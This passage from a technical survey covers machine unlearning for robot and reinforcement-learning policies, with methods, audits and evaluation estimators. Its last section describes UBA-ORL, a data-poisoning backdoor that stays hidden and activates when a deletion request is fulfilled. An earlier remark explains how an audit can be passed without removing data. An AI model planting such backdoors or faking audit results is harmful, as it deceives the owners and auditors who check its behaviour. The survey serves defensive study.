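These results probably overstate how much a world model can do for unlearning. The robot's corrections last only a few steps before the original policy takes over, so the model's errors have little time to build up, whereas a robot that has unlearned corridor A has to travel the whole length of B. Crosby and colleagues also collected their rollouts under the same conditions as the tests, but an old archive may come from a building that has since changed. If the purpose is deletion, the company would have to train the world model without the forget set. That model could apply what it learned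 about doors and wheels from any remaining recordings of A, but its only information about B itself would come from the same 20 trips.

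## Recordings shaped by the data to be removed

Even recordings that cover every relevant situation can be unsuitable for unlearning, because some of them may exist only because of the data to be removed. Suppose Ana teaches a household robot to carry things past the left side of a table. A week later, the robot already goes left, so Ben's corrections show it how to get round a chair on that side. If Ana then asks for removal, the developer can delete everything recorded under her name, but Ben's corrections will still lead the robot to the left. If Ana had never taught the robot, it would have behaved differently and Ben would have corrected it in other places.

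The same thing can happen without people, because an agent that learns by trial and error produces its own training data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), which traces how recorded experience affects such agents, describes a circular dependency in which experience changes the policy and the changed policy produces the next experience.

### The counterfactual policy

The counterfactual policy, which Pathak and Krishna write as π₋ᵤ, is trained on what the other users would have recorded if user u had never used the robot. The retrained reference is trained on what they actually recorded, with a robot that u had already influenced. If human operators drove every recorded trip, as in the delivery company's dataset, nobody's recordings depend on what the robot had learned, so the two standards are the same.

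Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, analyses the difference for a single training example. One can give the example less weight and repeat the rest of the log unchanged, or give it less weight and let the altered learner collect new data. For a small change in weight,

effect with new data = average effect with the log unchanged + effect of the change in which data the learner collects

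Rege proves that calculations on fixed logs can't recover the last term in general. Two environments can match in how likely every log was and in how the learner would respond to each one, yet differ in how the data change when the learner changes.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Rege explains this with a learner that tries a poor action, gets no reward and so switches to a better one. On the fixed log, ignoring the failure seems to improve the final policy. If the learner could act again, ignoring the failure would make the policy worse, because the failure prompted the switch. This explanation doesn't quite fit the update rule in Rege's worked example, where a reward of zero changes nothing, but many learners do respond to failure this way.

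Logs are enough under stricter conditions. If the learner affects future data only through its actions, the environment's probabilities cancel, as they did in the formula for repeating a recorded trajectory. A developer can then reweight the old data by how much more or less likely the changed policy would be to choose each recorded action. This works only if the old policy could have taken every action that the changed policy would take, which rules out a robot that always acts the same way in the same situation. After weeks of corrections, each weight would also be a product of thousands of ratios, so a few recordings would probably dominate the result.

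The missing term may be small in practice. Rege shows that it shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is low and the policy keeps some randomness. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect of removing training examples from simulated robots that learn by trial and error, then compared the estimates with actual retraining. For a four-legged robot, the rank correlation between the two was 0.191 when the estimate ignored the change in later data and 0.192 when it included it. For Half-Cheetah it was 0.218 either way. But these tests covered only two rounds of training, and someone who has corrected a robot for weeks has contributed far more than a few examples. Liu and colleagues also caution that the effect need not be small everywhere.

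### Takeovers and nudges

Pathak and Krishna measured the effect of removing all of one person's data. In one of their two tasks, a simulated delivery robot picks up an object, passes through a low or a high gap in a wall and puts the object down in a goal area. In the other, a simulated arm with three joints carries an object over a block and places it on a shelf. Scripted users take turns and disagree about how the robot should do the task. On the delivery task, user A prefers the low gap and a low drop position, B prefers the high gap and a high drop position, and C wants the robot to move slowly.

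In some experiments, users correct the robot by taking control as soon as it does something they dislike. They keep control until the end of the episode, so every recorded action is their own. This follows a method that Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues proposed in *HG-DAgger* (2018) because people are likely to give worse corrections when they have to supply actions without full control.

In other experiments, users only nudge the robot, and the log records a blend:

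a = (1 − α) · a_robot + α · a_user

Here a_robot is the action the robot would have taken, a_user is the action the user wanted, and α is the strength of the correction. At α = 0.3, the recorded action is 70% the robot's. At α = 1, it is entirely the user's, so a nudge is the same as a takeover.

Developers of real robots use both kinds of correction. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes FlowCorrect, a system in which the operator adds an offset to the robot's action instead of taking over. In *Training in Deployment* (2026), a robot learns from takeovers while it works, and the system labels each recorded action as the person's or the policy's. If several people took over, removing one person's data would require the label to identify the person as well.

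Pathak and Krishna measure how differently two policies act in the same 1,000 states. To allow for randomness in training, they divide this distance by a noise floor, the average distance between counterfactual runs that differ only in their training seeds. A result of 1 means that an edited robot is as close to the counterfactual one as counterfactual runs are to each other, on average. Most experiments used 20 seeds.

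### After takeovers, the order of training matters most

The obvious remedy is to delete u's corrections and train the original policy in one pass on everyone else's, mixed together. On the delivery task, this left the robot 1.30 noise floors from the counterfactual policy. To test whether u's influence on the other users caused this gap, Pathak and Krishna ran a control in which every user corrected the original robot instead of one already trained on other users' corrections. The distance was still 1.30, even though no user's corrections could depend on another's. On the arm task, the control reduced the error by 26%, so most of the error remained there too.

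One-pass retraining fails mainly because it loses the order in which the robot trained on sessions during deployment. Ordered replay starts from the policy saved just before u's first session and repeats every later update except u's, in the original order and with the same seeds. The robot ended 0.91 noise floors from the counterfactual run on the delivery task and 0.90 on the arm task. These distances can fall below 1, probably because the replay and the counterfactual run share their seeds. When Pathak and Krishna repeated the same sessions in random order, the delivery robot ended 0.44 noise floors farther away.

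One-pass retraining also favoured whoever came first in each round, regardless of whose data the researchers removed. With the order ABC, the robot matched A's preferences 25 percentage points more often than the counterfactual robot did. With the order CBA, it favoured C by 19 points. Adjusting the mixture in each batch didn't help, and neither did weighting the sessions by how much the original training had used them.

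Takeovers probably transmit little of the removed user's influence, because the recorded actions depend only on the situation and the person driving. The removed user can still affect where and why other users intervene. In the simulation, this effect was slight, and the number of corrections the others recorded stayed about the same.

Two quicker methods lowered the arm robot's success rate. After 200 steps of gradient ascent on the removed user's corrections, it fell from 76% to 54%. Pathak and Krishna also tried giving each user a small add-on network and deleting the removed user's network. This cut the success rate to 2%, because each add-on had learned to work with the others.

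These results depend on small differences. Before any removal, the deployed robots were only 1.0 to 1.75 noise floors from the counterfactual ones, so one person's entire influence was sometimes no larger than the effect of changing the seeds. Comparing methods seed by seed makes the averages more reliable. However, both policies are small networks with two hidden layers, and the scripted users never change their minds. Nobody can check ordered replay against the counterfactual policy in a real home, because that policy exists only in the simulation.

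### Ordered logs for larger models

Because order matters, an agent that learned in sessions can end up with any of several different policies when it is retrained from scratch on the retain set, which makes the retrained reference ambiguous. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) avoids this for language models by defining the reference as the original training run with the deleted examples blanked out. A log of that run records the order of the examples, the random seeds, the learning rates and the boundaries between updates. X removed a random 5% of the examples from the further training of a model with 2.8 billion parameters, repeated the run from the log and got exactly the same parameters as a separate run that gave those examples zero weight. With a smaller model, packing the remaining examples into new batches produced different parameters in all four tests.

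The training data were a fixed collection of text, so no later data could depend on the deleted examples. An ordered log lets a robot's developer be just as precise about the updates, but the log can't change what Ben recorded.

Ordered replay can also take almost as long as full retraining, because it must start before the first deleted example. If 20 deleted examples are scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the developer must repeat about 95% of the run on average. In X's test with the larger model, the replay took 3,136 seconds and the original run 3,183. Removing the data of someone who corrected a robot only in the final week of training would therefore require much less replay than removing the data of someone who corrected it from the start.

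The order of the training data also affects edits that don't repeat the training. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then made them unlearn one dataset with methods such as gradient ascent and NPO. The resulting loss of accuracy on mathematics problems varied by more than 20% between orders, and the models usually forgot most slowly when they had learned that dataset last. An edit that uses only the forget set isn't adjusted for this history, so the same number of steps may be too few for one robot and too many for another.

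### Nudges carry one person's habits into another's corrections

Suppose the robot steers 20 degrees to the left at the table because of Ana, and would otherwise go straight. Ben wants it to steer 10 degrees to the right and nudges it with α = 0.3. Counting left as positive, the log records

with Ana: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 11

without Ana: 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−10) = −3

The correction recorded under Ben's name therefore trains the robot to steer 11 degrees left at a point where Ben wanted it to go right. If he had taken over, he would have recorded 10 degrees right in both cases.

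Pathak and Krishna's results show the difference. The last two columns give the share of the removed user's influence that remains beyond what training noise explains, so 0 is as good as one can expect:

| Task and correction | Ordered replay, distance in noise floors | Influence left, ordered replay | Influence left, one-pass retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, takeover | 0.91 | −0.09 | +0.15 |
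| Arm, takeover | 0.90 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| Delivery, nudge (α = 0.3) | 1.50 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Arm, nudge (α = 0.3) | 1.69 | +0.26 | +0.25 |

For nudges, much of the error comes from one user's influence on another. When everyone corrected the original robot, the policy produced by one-pass retraining was closer to the counterfactual policy, with the distance falling by about half on the delivery task and by almost 60% on the arm task.

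No method that Pathak and Krishna tested reached the counterfactual policy at nudge strengths from 0.2 to 0.6. Ordered replay removed as much influence as noise allows at 0.1 and from 0.8 upwards. Strong nudges are nearly takeovers, and very weak ones presumably teach the robot too little to leave much influence.

Since the log also contains the robot's own action, a developer might try to subtract it. Ben's nudge in the example was 11 − 20 = −9, or 9 degrees to the right. Pathak and Krishna added each logged nudge to the action that the policy chose during the replay. For a robot that goes straight, this gives 9 degrees right, but Ben would have moved that robot only 3 degrees. He pushed harder because Ana's robot was farther from what he wanted. In general, the relabelled action is wrong by

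α · (π_replay(s) − π_deployed(s))

This relabelling did worse than plain ordered replay at every strength. That is surprising for weak nudges, because in the example the relabelled action is off by 6 degrees, while the original record is off by 14. One possible reason is that the relabelling error always pushes the replayed policy farther from the deployed one, so each session may enlarge the error in the next.

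Relabelling fell short even when Pathak and Krishna recalculated every correction from the action each scripted user truly wanted, which no operator could know. For strengths up to 0.3, this removed 43–64% of the excess preference for the removed user's habits, but the distance from the counterfactual policy barely improved, changing by between −13% and +8%. Ana's robot didn't go to the right side of the table, so Ben never corrected it there, and the log, like any archive with poor coverage, has no corrections from that side to relabel.

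### Training on without the person

An operator can also stop taking corrections from one person and keep taking them from others. Pathak and Krishna tested this with H, the scripted user who teaches the robot a bad placement and a gap preference. On the arm task, robots that H had corrected succeeded in 33% of episodes, compared with 60% for robots that had never interacted with H.

The other users' corrections removed the bad placement but only part of the gap preference. The figures below, averaged over ten seeds, show why. They come from the delivery task, with all the remaining users preferring the other gap, and give the robot's share of trips through H's gap minus the counterfactual policy's share:

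| H's old corrections | At removal | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the training data | +0.66 | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Deleted | +0.66 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

A quarter of every training batch comes from the replay buffer, which stores the corrections from all earlier sessions. While H's corrections stay in the buffer, the program keeps training the robot on the habit the other users are trying to correct, so live interaction alone doesn't finish the removal. With those corrections deleted, two rounds were nearly enough, which would mean 40 supervised episodes for two remaining users.

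*An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning* (2025) reports the same effect in models that learn tasks one after another. Old data in the buffer let a model partly relearn a task it had unlearned. Deleting the data didn't always prevent this, because accuracy on the unlearned task also rose when the model later learned similar tasks. A robot could likewise relearn Ana's habit from someone else who prefers the left side of the table, although a robot that had never met Ana might learn it too.

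Continued training also depends on people noticing the habit and objecting to it. When the simulated users noticed only 40% of the actions they disliked, about 7 percentage points more of the gap preference remained after four rounds, though with ten seeds this could be chance. When at most half of the remaining users opposed H's gap, the difference from the counterfactual robot disappeared, even with H's data in the buffer. The counterfactual robot probably used that gap fairly often too.

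The operator may not know whose corrections caused a fault. Pathak and Krishna used ordered replay to remove each user in turn and see how the robot's behaviour changed. The method identified H as the most influential of three users in 85–95% of runs. Among six users with random preferences and takeover corrections, its ranking of influence had a correlation of only 0.25 with the true ranking. Counting the corrections that pushed the robot toward the behaviour gave a correlation of 0.24 without any training.

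### A learner built for exact removal

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026), in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning*, instead design the learner so that a user's data can be removed later. Their environments have finite numbers of states S and actions A, and each of T users takes part in one episode of H steps. After a deletion request, the policies and stored data must have exactly the same probability distribution as if a dummy user had taken that user's place from the start. This requirement also covers the deleted user's effect on everyone who came later.

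The learner keeps running totals of how often it took each action in each state, how often each next state followed, and how much reward it earned. It adds random noise to these totals and chooses its policy using only the noisy ones. Suppose a true total was 100 and noise made it 103. Without one person's data, the true total would have been 99, and noise of 4 would also have given 103. When that person asks for removal, the learner corrects the true total and keeps the old noisy total with a probability chosen so that the final distribution exactly matches the one it would have had without the person's data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, that probability is about 97% in this example.

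If the program keeps every noisy total, the policies don't change, so the later users' episodes remain valid because those users would have met the same policies. To limit the number of checks, Nguyen-Tang and Arora store the totals in a binary tree, where one person's data affect only about log₂T sums for T users, or about 20 for a million.

When the program rejects a noisy total, it has to replace it and run the learner again with users who came afterwards. This requires new episodes. The chance of it happening is at most

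ρ · √(2 log₂T)

where ρ limits how much one user can change the probability of any outcome. With a million users and ρ = 0.01, it is about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, the procedure needs only an episode from the dummy user, whom the designer can invent.

A developer without an environment can't skip the reruns and keep the exact guarantee. But leaving the policies unchanged would still satisfy the definition of approximate unlearning with ε = 0 and δ = ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the probability of any outcome would be within one percentage point of its value with the dummy user.

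The noise makes the agent worse while it learns. The usual measure is regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that their learner's regret is at most

H²√(SAT) + H³S²A + H^2.5 · S²A/ρ

and that no learner with the same limit ρ can guarantee less than the order of

H√(SAT) + HSA/ρ

The terms with ρ are the regret added to the bound to reduce the work of removal. For 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ρ = 0.01, the last term of the upper bound is about 12.6 million. If each step can earn at most 1, 10,000 users could provide a total reward of at most 100,000, so the bound guarantees nothing at that scale. With far more users, a developer can choose ρ so that the noise does not change the order of the regret. The expected work for a removal then grows roughly with the square root of the number of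 users, while the work of retraining grows in proportion to the number of users.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora report no experiments, and their proof doesn't cover neural networks such as those in robot policies. Their method's memory use also grows in proportion to the number of users. *Online Learning and Unlearning* (2025) studies approximate removal in a simpler setting without states. Its benchmark for regret changes after each deletion because the best choice for the remaining data may differ.

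A company can't apply the exact method to a robot it has already trained, because the noise has to be in the totals before the first user arrives. An ordered log also has to be started in advance, because nobody can reconstruct the seeds and the order of the updates from the corrections alone.

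## Checking the result without running the agent

Most developers have not prepared for removal in these ways. They have to edit the policy approximately and then find out whether the edit worked, which involves three separate questions:

| Question | What the developer needs besides the edited policy | How far recordings go |
|---|---|---|
| Are traces of the removed data still detectable? | The forget set, similar recordings that training never used, and retrained policies for comparison | They can reveal traces, but only to the tests somebody tries |
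| Does the policy act like a retrained one? | Several retrained policies | They can answer this for recorded situations |
| Does it still work in closed loop? | An environment, or recordings that cover what the edited policy will do | They allow an estimate, often a poor one |

### How TrajAuditor looks for traces

Gong and colleagues built TrajAuditor, the auditor used to evaluate TrajDeleter, after a simpler test failed. That test relied on many models making smaller errors on data they have trained on. On Hopper, however, agents' average error in fitting the Q equation was 6.5 both for trajectories they had trained on and for those they had not. When different policies had collected the two sets, the averages were 6.8 and 44.7. The error therefore depended on which policy had collected the trajectory, not on whether the agent had trained on it.

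TrajAuditor compares estimated values instead. For each trajectory in the forget set, it works as follows:

1. Five copies of the original agent train for another 5,000 steps on the full dataset. These copies, called shadow agents, have certainly learned from the trajectory.
2. Each shadow agent chooses an action in every recorded state, and its value function rates that action. This gives a list of Q-values, one for each time step.
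3. The program repeats this in four rounds with a little random noise added to the states, which gives 20 lists in total.
4. It averages the lists and measures how far each one is from the average.
5. It makes the same kind of list for the edited agent and measures that distance too.
6. If a standard test for outliers finds the edited agent's distance unusually large, TrajAuditor counts the trajectory as forgotten. Otherwise it flags the trajectory as still influencing the agent.

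None of these steps needs an environment. Continuing to train copies of the original agent, instead of training shadow agents from scratch, cut the time by 97.8%.

Gong and colleagues tested TrajAuditor on agents whose training data they knew. When it identified a trajectory as training data, it was right 98.9% of the time (its precision), but it identified only 80.3% of the trajectories the agents had trained on (its recall). The trajectories it misses make any unlearning method look more effective than it is. Even a method that did nothing would appear to have removed about 20% of the data.

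Dividing the flagged share by the recall roughly corrects for missed trajectories. For PLAS-P agents on Hopper, with 1% of the data removed, TrajAuditor flagged 40.5% of the forgotten trajectories, and its recall was 54.0%. About 75% of those trajectories may therefore still influence the agent. The true share may be higher, because an edit can leave traces that are fainter and harder to recognise.

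The precision is also less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the mix of trajectories in the test. If 99% of the trajectories are training data, an auditor that flags everything has a precision of 99%. The false-alarm rate in retrained agents is a better guide, and its average was at most 3.7% for every combination of task and removal rate.

A more basic problem is that TrajDeleter lowers estimated values in the forgotten states, and TrajAuditor measures changes in those same values. The edit can therefore score well just by meeting its own objective, and an agent with a ruined value function would also pass. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence of forgetting depends on the auditor and recommend developing better ones.

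### Membership tests for robot policies

A cloned policy has no value function for TrajAuditor to examine, but its actions can reveal which data it was trained on. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained OpenVLA and a model called π0-fast on half the demonstrations in a set of simulated tabletop tasks and kept the other half for comparison. They gave the policies recorded images and instructions and measured how far the generated actions were from the recorded ones. For single steps, this distance separated OpenVLA's training data from the rest with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over whole demonstrations, the score was 1.00.

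With OpenVLA, a tester doesn't even need the recorded actions. Peng and colleagues also scored each demonstration by how smoothly the policy moved when given its images:

smoothness = −(1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ ‖âₜ − âₜ₋₁‖

Here âₜ is the action that the policy generates at step t, and T is the number of steps. OpenVLA's actions were smoother on demonstrations it had trained on, and a test using only this difference scored 0.999. The same test averaged only about 0.61 for π0-fast.

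These tests need recordings and the policy's outputs, so a developer without an environment can use them. But a developer could pass them without removing anything. Peng and colleagues found that randomly switching off parts of OpenVLA's network while it ran lowered the score for single steps from about 0.92 to 0.72, and the robot still succeeded in 67.2% of runs. This didn't change the policy's weights, so it only made the traces harder to see.

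Peng and colleagues did not test unlearned policies, for which the target score is less obvious. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), a study of language models, used exact retraining to measure how a model scores when it has never seen the data. It concludes that a score near chance is evidence of forgetting only once such a reference has shown what chance is. No approximate method in that study removed the membership traces, produced the targeted change and kept the model useful at the same time.

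*SMI* (2026) argues that membership inference is the wrong tool for auditing unlearning and that errors are unavoidable. It instead estimates statistically what proportion of the forget set still resembles training data, without needing shadow models.

### Comparing an edit with independent retraining

Li and colleagues have done the most thorough audit of a robot policy so far. They used the robot arm that had learned to topple its target from 30 bad demonstrations in a set of 130. Its policy was an ACT network, which predicts 50 movements at a time. They retrained this policy several times on the 100 good demonstrations, with different random seeds, and compared every edited policy with the retrained ones.

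To compare behaviour, Li and colleagues gave the policies the same recorded observations and measured how far apart their actions were. They used the average distance between retrained policies as a floor, similar to Pathak and Krishna's noise floor. They measured this floor separately for different parts of the task because it varied fourfold between those parts.

To look for traces of the 30 removed demonstrations, Li and colleagues compared the policy's copying loss on them with its loss on 10 similar ones that no policy had trained on. The membership score is the probability that a randomly chosen removed demonstration has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unused one. Retrained policies averaged 0.639, although they had trained on neither group. When the researchers shuffled the labels, random groupings of so few demonstrations produced similar scores. A tester who expected 0.5 might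 therefore have wrongly concluded that a retrained policy had trained on the removed demonstrations.

The table gives the distances at the states where the bad demonstrations diverge from the good ones:

| Policy | Distance from the retrained policy | Membership score | Loss on removed demonstrations, relative to retrained policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.81 (the floor) | 0.639 | 1.00 |
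| Unedited | 3.99 | 1.000 | 0.22 |
| Continued training on good demonstrations | 3.92 | 1.000 | 0.19 |
| Redirection | 3.45 | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 5.25 | 0.650 | 0.84 |
| Gradient ascent, 400 steps | 7.97 | 0.533 | 1.83 |

Redirection, which trains the policy toward good recorded actions at these states, closed about 25% of the gap between the unedited policy and the floor, measured over the 25 movements that the robot carries out before it predicts again. Measured over all 50 predicted movements, it closed 75%. The amount of unlearning found in an audit can therefore depend heavily on which movements are counted.

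The edit that restored success in 18 of 20 trials on the real arm still had a membership score of 1.000, because the membership test averages the loss over the whole recording and the states where the edit changed the policy made up only 8.6% of the removed recordings. In those states, the loss rose to about the level of a retrained policy, but in the final part of each demonstration it hardly changed. Redirection had the same effect on a larger pretrained model, where success rose from 2 to 17 of 20 trials and the membership score stayed at 1.000.

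In these trials, Li and colleagues tested one policy after another, so changes in the set-up over time could have affected the comparison. They did use the same 20 starting positions for every policy and scored the videos without knowing which policy they showed.

Gradient ascent had the opposite effect. After 200 steps, its membership score nearly matched that of the retrained policies, so a test based on this score alone would have accepted it. But its actions had moved away from those of the retrained policy, and it succeeded in only 7 of 20 trials on the real arm.

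The membership score doesn't detect this kind of damage because it depends only on the order of the losses. If an edit doubles every loss, the removed demonstrations rank where they did before. After 400 steps of gradient ascent, the loss on the removed demonstrations was 83% higher than in policies never trained on them, which is a sign of tampering even though the score looks normal. Li and colleagues therefore report the size of the loss alongside the ranking.

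Whether gradient ascent passed also depended partly on the random seed used to train the starting policy. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more starting policies, trained the same way from different seeds. After the same number of steps, the membership scores were 0.913 and 0.863, so the ranking test still detected traces. Redirection scored 1.000 with all three starting policies.

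### Why the audit can refute deletion but not certify it

Li and colleagues then combined the measurements into one test. They trained 19 clean policies and described each policy by three numbers: how far its actions are from those of the retrained policies, how far its loss on the removed demonstrations is from theirs, and how far its membership score is from 0.639. From these they calculated how unusual an edited policy is among the retrained ones. The p-value is

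p = (1 + number of retrained policies at least as unusual) / (19 + 1)

If an edited policy were interchangeable with the 19 retrained ones, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the most unusual of the group, which would give p = 0.05, the lowest value possible with that many retrained policies. All nine ACT policies in the audit, including the unedited one, got this value. None came close to passing, as their unusualness scores ranged from 16 to 57, while the most unusual retrained policy scored 3.3.

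A rejection is strong evidence against deletion, but a pass is weaker evidence for it. An edited policy might pass because it is like a retrained one, or because the three measurements miss the difference. Another membership test might still find traces, and the policy might act differently in situations that the recordings lack. Also, with only five retrained policies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, so no edit could fail at the 0.05 level.

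*Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026), a study of financial models, suggests a way to find out whether a test is sensitive enough. Its audit retrains models under several seeds, both with and without the deleted period, and computes

d′ = (average loss without the data − average loss with the data) / pooled standard deviation

where both losses are measured on the deleted period. If d′ is near zero, the two groups overlap. The test then can't distinguish models that saw the data from models that did not, and an edited model that passes it has shown nothing.

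Some developers claim a formal guarantee with values for ε and δ. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) proposes a way to test such claims. The guarantee limits how well any test can distinguish an edited model from a retrained one, so a test that exceeds this limit disproves the claim. Standard differential privacy audits are too weak here because they consider removing one data point, whereas an unlearning guarantee has to cover any subset of the forget set.

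All these comparisons require retraining, which unlearning is supposed to avoid. A developer who can train 19 clean policies could release one of them instead. The audit is more useful for testing a method on a small model before applying it to one too expensive to retrain. Even then, the results may not transfer, since gradient ascent gave different results on three versions of the same small policy.

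Clean membership scores also don't show that a robot still works. Li and colleagues compared 14 methods in simulation. One of them, EU-k, came within 0.008 of the retrained policies' membership score, but the resulting policy could no longer do the task.

### Estimating performance from old episodes

The standard way to estimate how well a changed policy would do, without running it, is to give more weight to recordings that resemble its behaviour. If the edited policy is three times as likely as the old one to choose the actions in a recorded trip, that trip counts three times. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the estimate for n recorded trips as

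J(π′) ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ wᵢ R(τᵢ), with wᵢ = Πₜ π′(aₜ|sₜ) / π(aₜ|sₜ)

where J is the expected return, R(τᵢ) is the return of trip i and wᵢ is its weight. The method is called importance weighting. The environment's probabilities again cancel, and the estimate is correct on average, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action that the edited one would take.

A single estimate can still be far from that average. Suppose the old delivery robot passed ten corners on each trip, and at each corner it took the cycle lane 90% of the time and the pavement 10%. The edited robot does the reverse. The ratio for taking the pavement is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a recorded trip on which the old robot took the pavement at all ten corners has a weight of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

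The edited robot would make such a trip about 35% of the time, but the old one would do so only once in ten billion trips. An archive of ten thousand trips almost certainly contains none, and most of the trips it does contain have tiny weights. If every trip earned the same return, the estimate would typically be about 1% of the true value.

Developers can make the estimate less variable by capping the weights or dividing by their sum. In the example, dividing by the sum would correct the scale, but one or two trips with six pavement choices would usually outweigh all the others combined. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) examines the related problem of checking whether reweighted recordings have become comparable, and argues that both capping and normalising bias this check toward a perfect result when the weights vary widely.

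The problem grows faster the more the edit changes. Jiang and Xie show that, if no single ratio exceeds c, the number of recordings needed for an episode of H steps can grow in proportion to cᴴ. For 150 steps, cᴴ is about 4 if c is 1.01, but about 1.6 million if c is 1.1. Importance weighting may therefore be usable for an edit that changes only one or two decisions per episode, but it is much less promising for one that slightly shifts every movement of an arm.

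A developer may not even be able to tell from the recordings how uncertain the estimate is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the weights is 2.8 for episodes of 4 steps, 256 for 16 steps and 5.8 billion for 64. The variance measured from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower for 64 steps than for 32, although the true variance is higher, because the very large weights were too rare to appear in the sample. A developer could likewise see a misleadingly small error bar because the archive contains none of the trips with very large weights.

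The formula also needs the old policy's probability of choosing each action. If human operators drove the trips, the company has to estimate these probabilities.

### Estimators that use states instead of whole episodes

Jiang and Xie illustrate the weakness with an environment that has one state and two actions. If the old policy chose at random, even a fairly small dataset shows what each action earns, so any policy should be easy to evaluate. But for a policy that always takes the same action, importance weighting can use only recordings in which the old policy took that action at every step. For ten steps, that is one recording in 1,024. The method treats every sequence of actions as unique, although all of them pass through the same state.

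Newer estimators avoid this by weighting each recorded step separately:

w(s,a) = d′(s,a) / d(s,a)

Here d′ and d are how often the edited and old policies reach state s and take action a. This method is called marginalised importance sampling. Its weights don't multiply over the episode, so they need not grow with the episode's length. But d′ depends on how the environment responds to the edited policy, so the developer has to estimate the ratio d′/d from the recordings.

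The ratio is also the coverage ratio applied to states and actions together, so it is large wherever coverage is poor. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) notes that collecting more logs from the old policy alone does not guarantee that the estimate approaches the right value. In the corridor example, a better statistical method would still have only 20 recorded trips through corridor B to work with.

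Fitted Q evaluation uses a value function instead of weights. The program starts with an arbitrary Q and repeatedly fits a new one:

Q_new(s,a) ≈ r + γ · E[Q_old(s′,a′)]

Here a′ is the action the edited policy would choose. After enough rounds, the average value at the starting states is the estimate of the return. The developer should fit this value function from scratch, because unlearning may have distorted the agent's own.

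Fitted Q evaluation is prone to the same extrapolation error as offline training. Jiang and Xie also explain that a network may fail to learn the true value function even if it can represent it. The usual guarantee requires that the network can also represent the result of every intermediate fit.

*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) explains that efficient estimators are available if the recordings include every state that carries an action's effects forward. Without these states, the variance of general methods usually grows exponentially with episode length. This also applies to doubly robust estimators, which combine weights with a model of value.

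A delivery robot's logs may fail this condition because its camera doesn't record the cyclist behind it. A language-model agent's history can serve as the state, but it hardly ever repeats. Two episodes that differ in one early action never reach the same history again, so the ratio for each step is again the product of all the earlier ratios.

*What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* belongs to a recent line of research that reduces variance by evaluating only policies close to the current one. For unlearning, this approach would work better for correcting a small fault than for removing a habit that shapes most of what the agent does.

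### When deletion activates hidden behaviour

A safety check made before a deletion may not be valid afterwards. *UBA-ORL* shows that someone who contributes data to an agent trained offline can plant harmful behaviour that stays largely hidden after normal training and emerges when the agent's owner fulfils a deletion request. The effect varied in strength between tasks and training algorithms, and in one setting the harm was partly visible before the deletion.

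Retraining from scratch on the remaining data can have the same result, so the cause need not be a faulty edit. An edited policy could then match the retrained reference perfectly and still be unsafe. Tests for traces or for similarity to a retrained policy would miss this, because the reference has the same fault.

*UBA-ORL* calls for audits of the agent both before and after unlearning. The owner should treat the edited policy as a new release and repeat the safety tests, even if the unlearning request was valid and the old version passed them all. If a contributor asks to delete only part of their data, it also makes sense to inspect the rest. Without an environment, the owner can run both versions on the same recorded observations and investigate any unexpected differences, but the harmful behaviour may appear only in situations that nobody recorded.
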